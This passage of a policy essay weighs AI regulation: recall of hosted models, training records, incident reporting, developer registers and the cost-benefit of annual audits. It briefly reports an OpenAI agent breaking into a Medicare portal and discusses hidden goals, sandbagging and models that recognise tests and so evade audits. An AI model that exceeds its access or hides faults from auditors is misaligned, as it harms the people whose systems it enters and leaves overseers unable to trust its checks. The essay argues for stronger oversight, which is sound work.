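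The provider of a hosted model can also replace a faulty version with another within hours. But the replacement may have faults of its own, and a customer's product may depend on the withdrawn version. A hospital that uses the model to sort urgent messages, for example, would need advance warning or a fallback.

In the EU, the Commission can demand the withdrawal or recall of a model. The Illinois General Assembly relied instead on fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue just above $500 million, the first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. A fine is a poor substitute for an order to stop using a faulty version of a model, particularly when the developer has complied with every rule and so cannot be fined.

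The argument supports giving a regulator the power to order changes to hosted models after a confirmed failure, or after a test result that others can reproduce. The regulator would need engineers who can judge whether the fault lies in the weights, and a way to reach every provider. Neither would help much with published weights, since nobody can recall the copies people already have.

### Control of the training process

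Sterilisation processes are validated because no inspection can fully verify the result, and the same reason applies to AI models. But AI developers have no equivalent of the measured rate at which heat kills spores, so nobody can calculate how likely a training run is to produce a hidden goal.

A rule that prescribes how to train a model might only produce paperwork if no one has measured how the process affects the result. The American frameworks partly avoid this problem by letting each developer choose its own methods, but a developer can then set itself an easy standard, and an auditor who finds that it fully complied will have learned little about the model.

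Two parts of process control still apply to AI. Developers can keep records of the training data, the scoring rules and the changes between versions, so that investigators can trace a fault and find other models that may share it. Requiring these records would cost little and would make a later order more precise. Regulators can also require a blind test, equivalent to spore strips, in which the team that normally checks a developer's models has to find planted faults. Ideally, someone outside the company would plant the faults and leave some copies of the model without them, so that the test also measures false alarms.

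An exercise in which a team searches for planted faults would measure the check rather than the training, and planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Even so, if a team misses most of the planted faults, a regulator has a concrete reason not to rely on that team's reports of finding no faults.

### Reports and a register

Of these checks, compulsory reporting depends least on current technology, and the case for it is strong because so few AI failures come to light through companies' own monitoring. In California and Illinois, members of the public can also report incidents.

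But the California and Illinois definitions of a critical safety incident leave out most near misses. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal. On the known facts, this would probably not have qualified under either law, because nobody was hurt, no catastrophic damage occurred and the agent did not deceive OpenAI to escape its controls. When the FAA justified its new design rule, it could cite airlines' reports of hidden failures that had not yet caused an accident. AI developers should similarly have to report any confirmed case in which a model bypasses an access restriction, even if no harm follows.

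A short reporting deadline helps only after someone has noticed the failure. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline would have made OpenAI send its email at least 26 days earlier, but it would not have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI documented the breach.

It is also hard to know how much reporting already happens. Mumtaz and colleagues searched public accounts of AI incidents for keywords suggesting a formal report, and found none in 82.9 per cent of the cases to which they applied the EU's rule on serious incidents. This figure is weak evidence of whether companies obey such a law, because a confidential report might leave no public trace and most of the incidents happened before the EU's reporting duty existed.

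Reports from outsiders can help a regulator decide where to look. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted their performance at later inspections. They also warn that people in some neighbourhoods complain less than people elsewhere about the same problems. A count of AI complaints would have similar gaps, because a user who gets a plausible wrong answer may never complain.

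To turn reports into failure rates, a regulator needs to know how much people use the models. From January 2027, Illinois will require each large developer to file a disclosure statement listing its owners, offices and three contact people, and the state will publish a list of the developers. This information would help an official who needs to call someone urgently, but it doesn't show which products use a model, which of those products can make payments or delete files, or how many hours their agents run.

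A useful register could begin with hosted products that can take high-stakes actions, since the provider already has a customer for each one. The provider would report total use, and the customer would report what the product can do. Registering every chatbot would cost more for little added benefit.

### What an annual audit would have to achieve

The Illinois audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law. The auditor reviews documents and internal controls but doesn't have to test a model, which greatly reduces the share of faults the audit can uncover. Suppose a developer's own tests would catch half of all serious faults, and one developer in ten would skip or botch those tests without an audit. Even if the auditor always noticed, the audit would lead to the discovery of only 5 per cent of the faults. If the auditor tested the model directly, the measured success rates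 of present audits would be a better guide to how many faults it would find.

Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law, so we can only guess what one would cost. The auditors in the British sandbagging game worked 240 hours in total, which would cost $240,000 even at $1,000 an hour. A team of ten working on an audit for a year would cost $5 million at $500,000 per person. The trade group CCIA estimates that the federal government would save about $600 billion through 2035 by overriding state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it can't be used to work out the cost of an audit.

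The table below gives the break-even probability of a serious fault. Except in the last column, it assumes that finding the fault averts $1 billion of harm, the amount in the state laws. The third column adds a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm that costs $100 million, for example by delaying a release.

| Chance that the audit leads to the fault's discovery | $5 million audit | $5 million audit with false alarms | $50 million audit | $5 million audit, $10 billion of harm |
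|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (AI agent with its best tool) | 0.9% | 1.7% | 8.6% | 0.09% |
| 35.5% (AI agent using conversation) | 1.4% | 2.8% | 14% | 0.14% |
| 13% (AI agent looking for a hidden goal) | 3.8% | 7.4% | 38% | 0.4% |
| 5% (compliance audit in the example) | 10% | 18% | 100% | 1% |

Suppose a regulator believes that the probability of such a fault is between 3 and 8 per cent. At $5 million, an audit that matches either of the top two rows is worth its cost throughout this range, even with the false alarms. The compliance audit isn't worth its cost at any probability in the range unless the harm is much more than $1 billion.

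The assumed harm can therefore change whether the argument supports a check, and nobody can measure that harm in advance. Even the two halves of the legal definition imply different amounts of harm. At the $3 million per life that the FAA used for its wiring rule, 50 deaths count as $150 million, which raises the break-even probability for the audit by conversation from 1.4 to 9.4 per cent. The price matters too, but a tenfold error in the price seems less likely than a tenfold error in the harm.

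A regulator can improve coverage more easily than any other input. Adding a direct test of the model to the Illinois audit could raise coverage from 5 to 35.5 per cent, which would cut the break-even probability by a factor of seven if the audit's price stayed the same. If the audit cost seven times as much, adding the test would gain nothing. These success rates come from planted faults in models that the auditors could question freely, and real coverage could be much closer to zero if a model recognises tests.

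The calculation also assumes that developers fix every fault auditors find. If they fix only half, every figure in the second column doubles.

### When a clean audit makes things worse

A weak audit can do harm if people trust it. Suppose a clean result persuades customers to give a model more high-stakes work, so that a missed fault does a fraction g more harm than it would have done without the audit. If c is the coverage, p the probability of the fault and H the harm, then the audit averts

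p × H × [c − (1 − c) × g]

This is negative whenever g is greater than c ÷ (1 − c). An audit with 5 per cent coverage therefore increases the expected harm if it leads to 6 per cent more such work. With 35.5 per cent coverage, the increase would have to exceed 55 per cent. The formula ignores the benefits of using sound models more, which may be large. But a clean result from the weaker audit gives little reason for more trust, because it lowers a 5 per cent probability of a fault only to about 4.8 per cent.

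Companies do use audits in this way. According to Raji and colleagues, the facial recognition company Clearview AI used a civil liberties organisation's method to claim that its system was 100 per cent accurate for every demographic group, but did not address the legal and ethical objections to how it had collected the faces. California's SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer could therefore gain some legal protection from an audit that had little chance of finding the fault.

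Auditors also have reasons to be lenient. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central fund rather than by the companies they inspected. Other studies found that car owners chose lenient inspectors when they could. Illinois forbids payments that depend on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year.

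Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law. It could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. California must publish criteria for applicant auditors by January 2028, when the first Illinois audits are also due. Those criteria could require applicants to search for planted faults in a mix of faulty and sound models. If each audit report then had to state how many planted faults the auditor found in that test and how many sound models it wrongly flagged, customers could judge how far to trust a clean audit.
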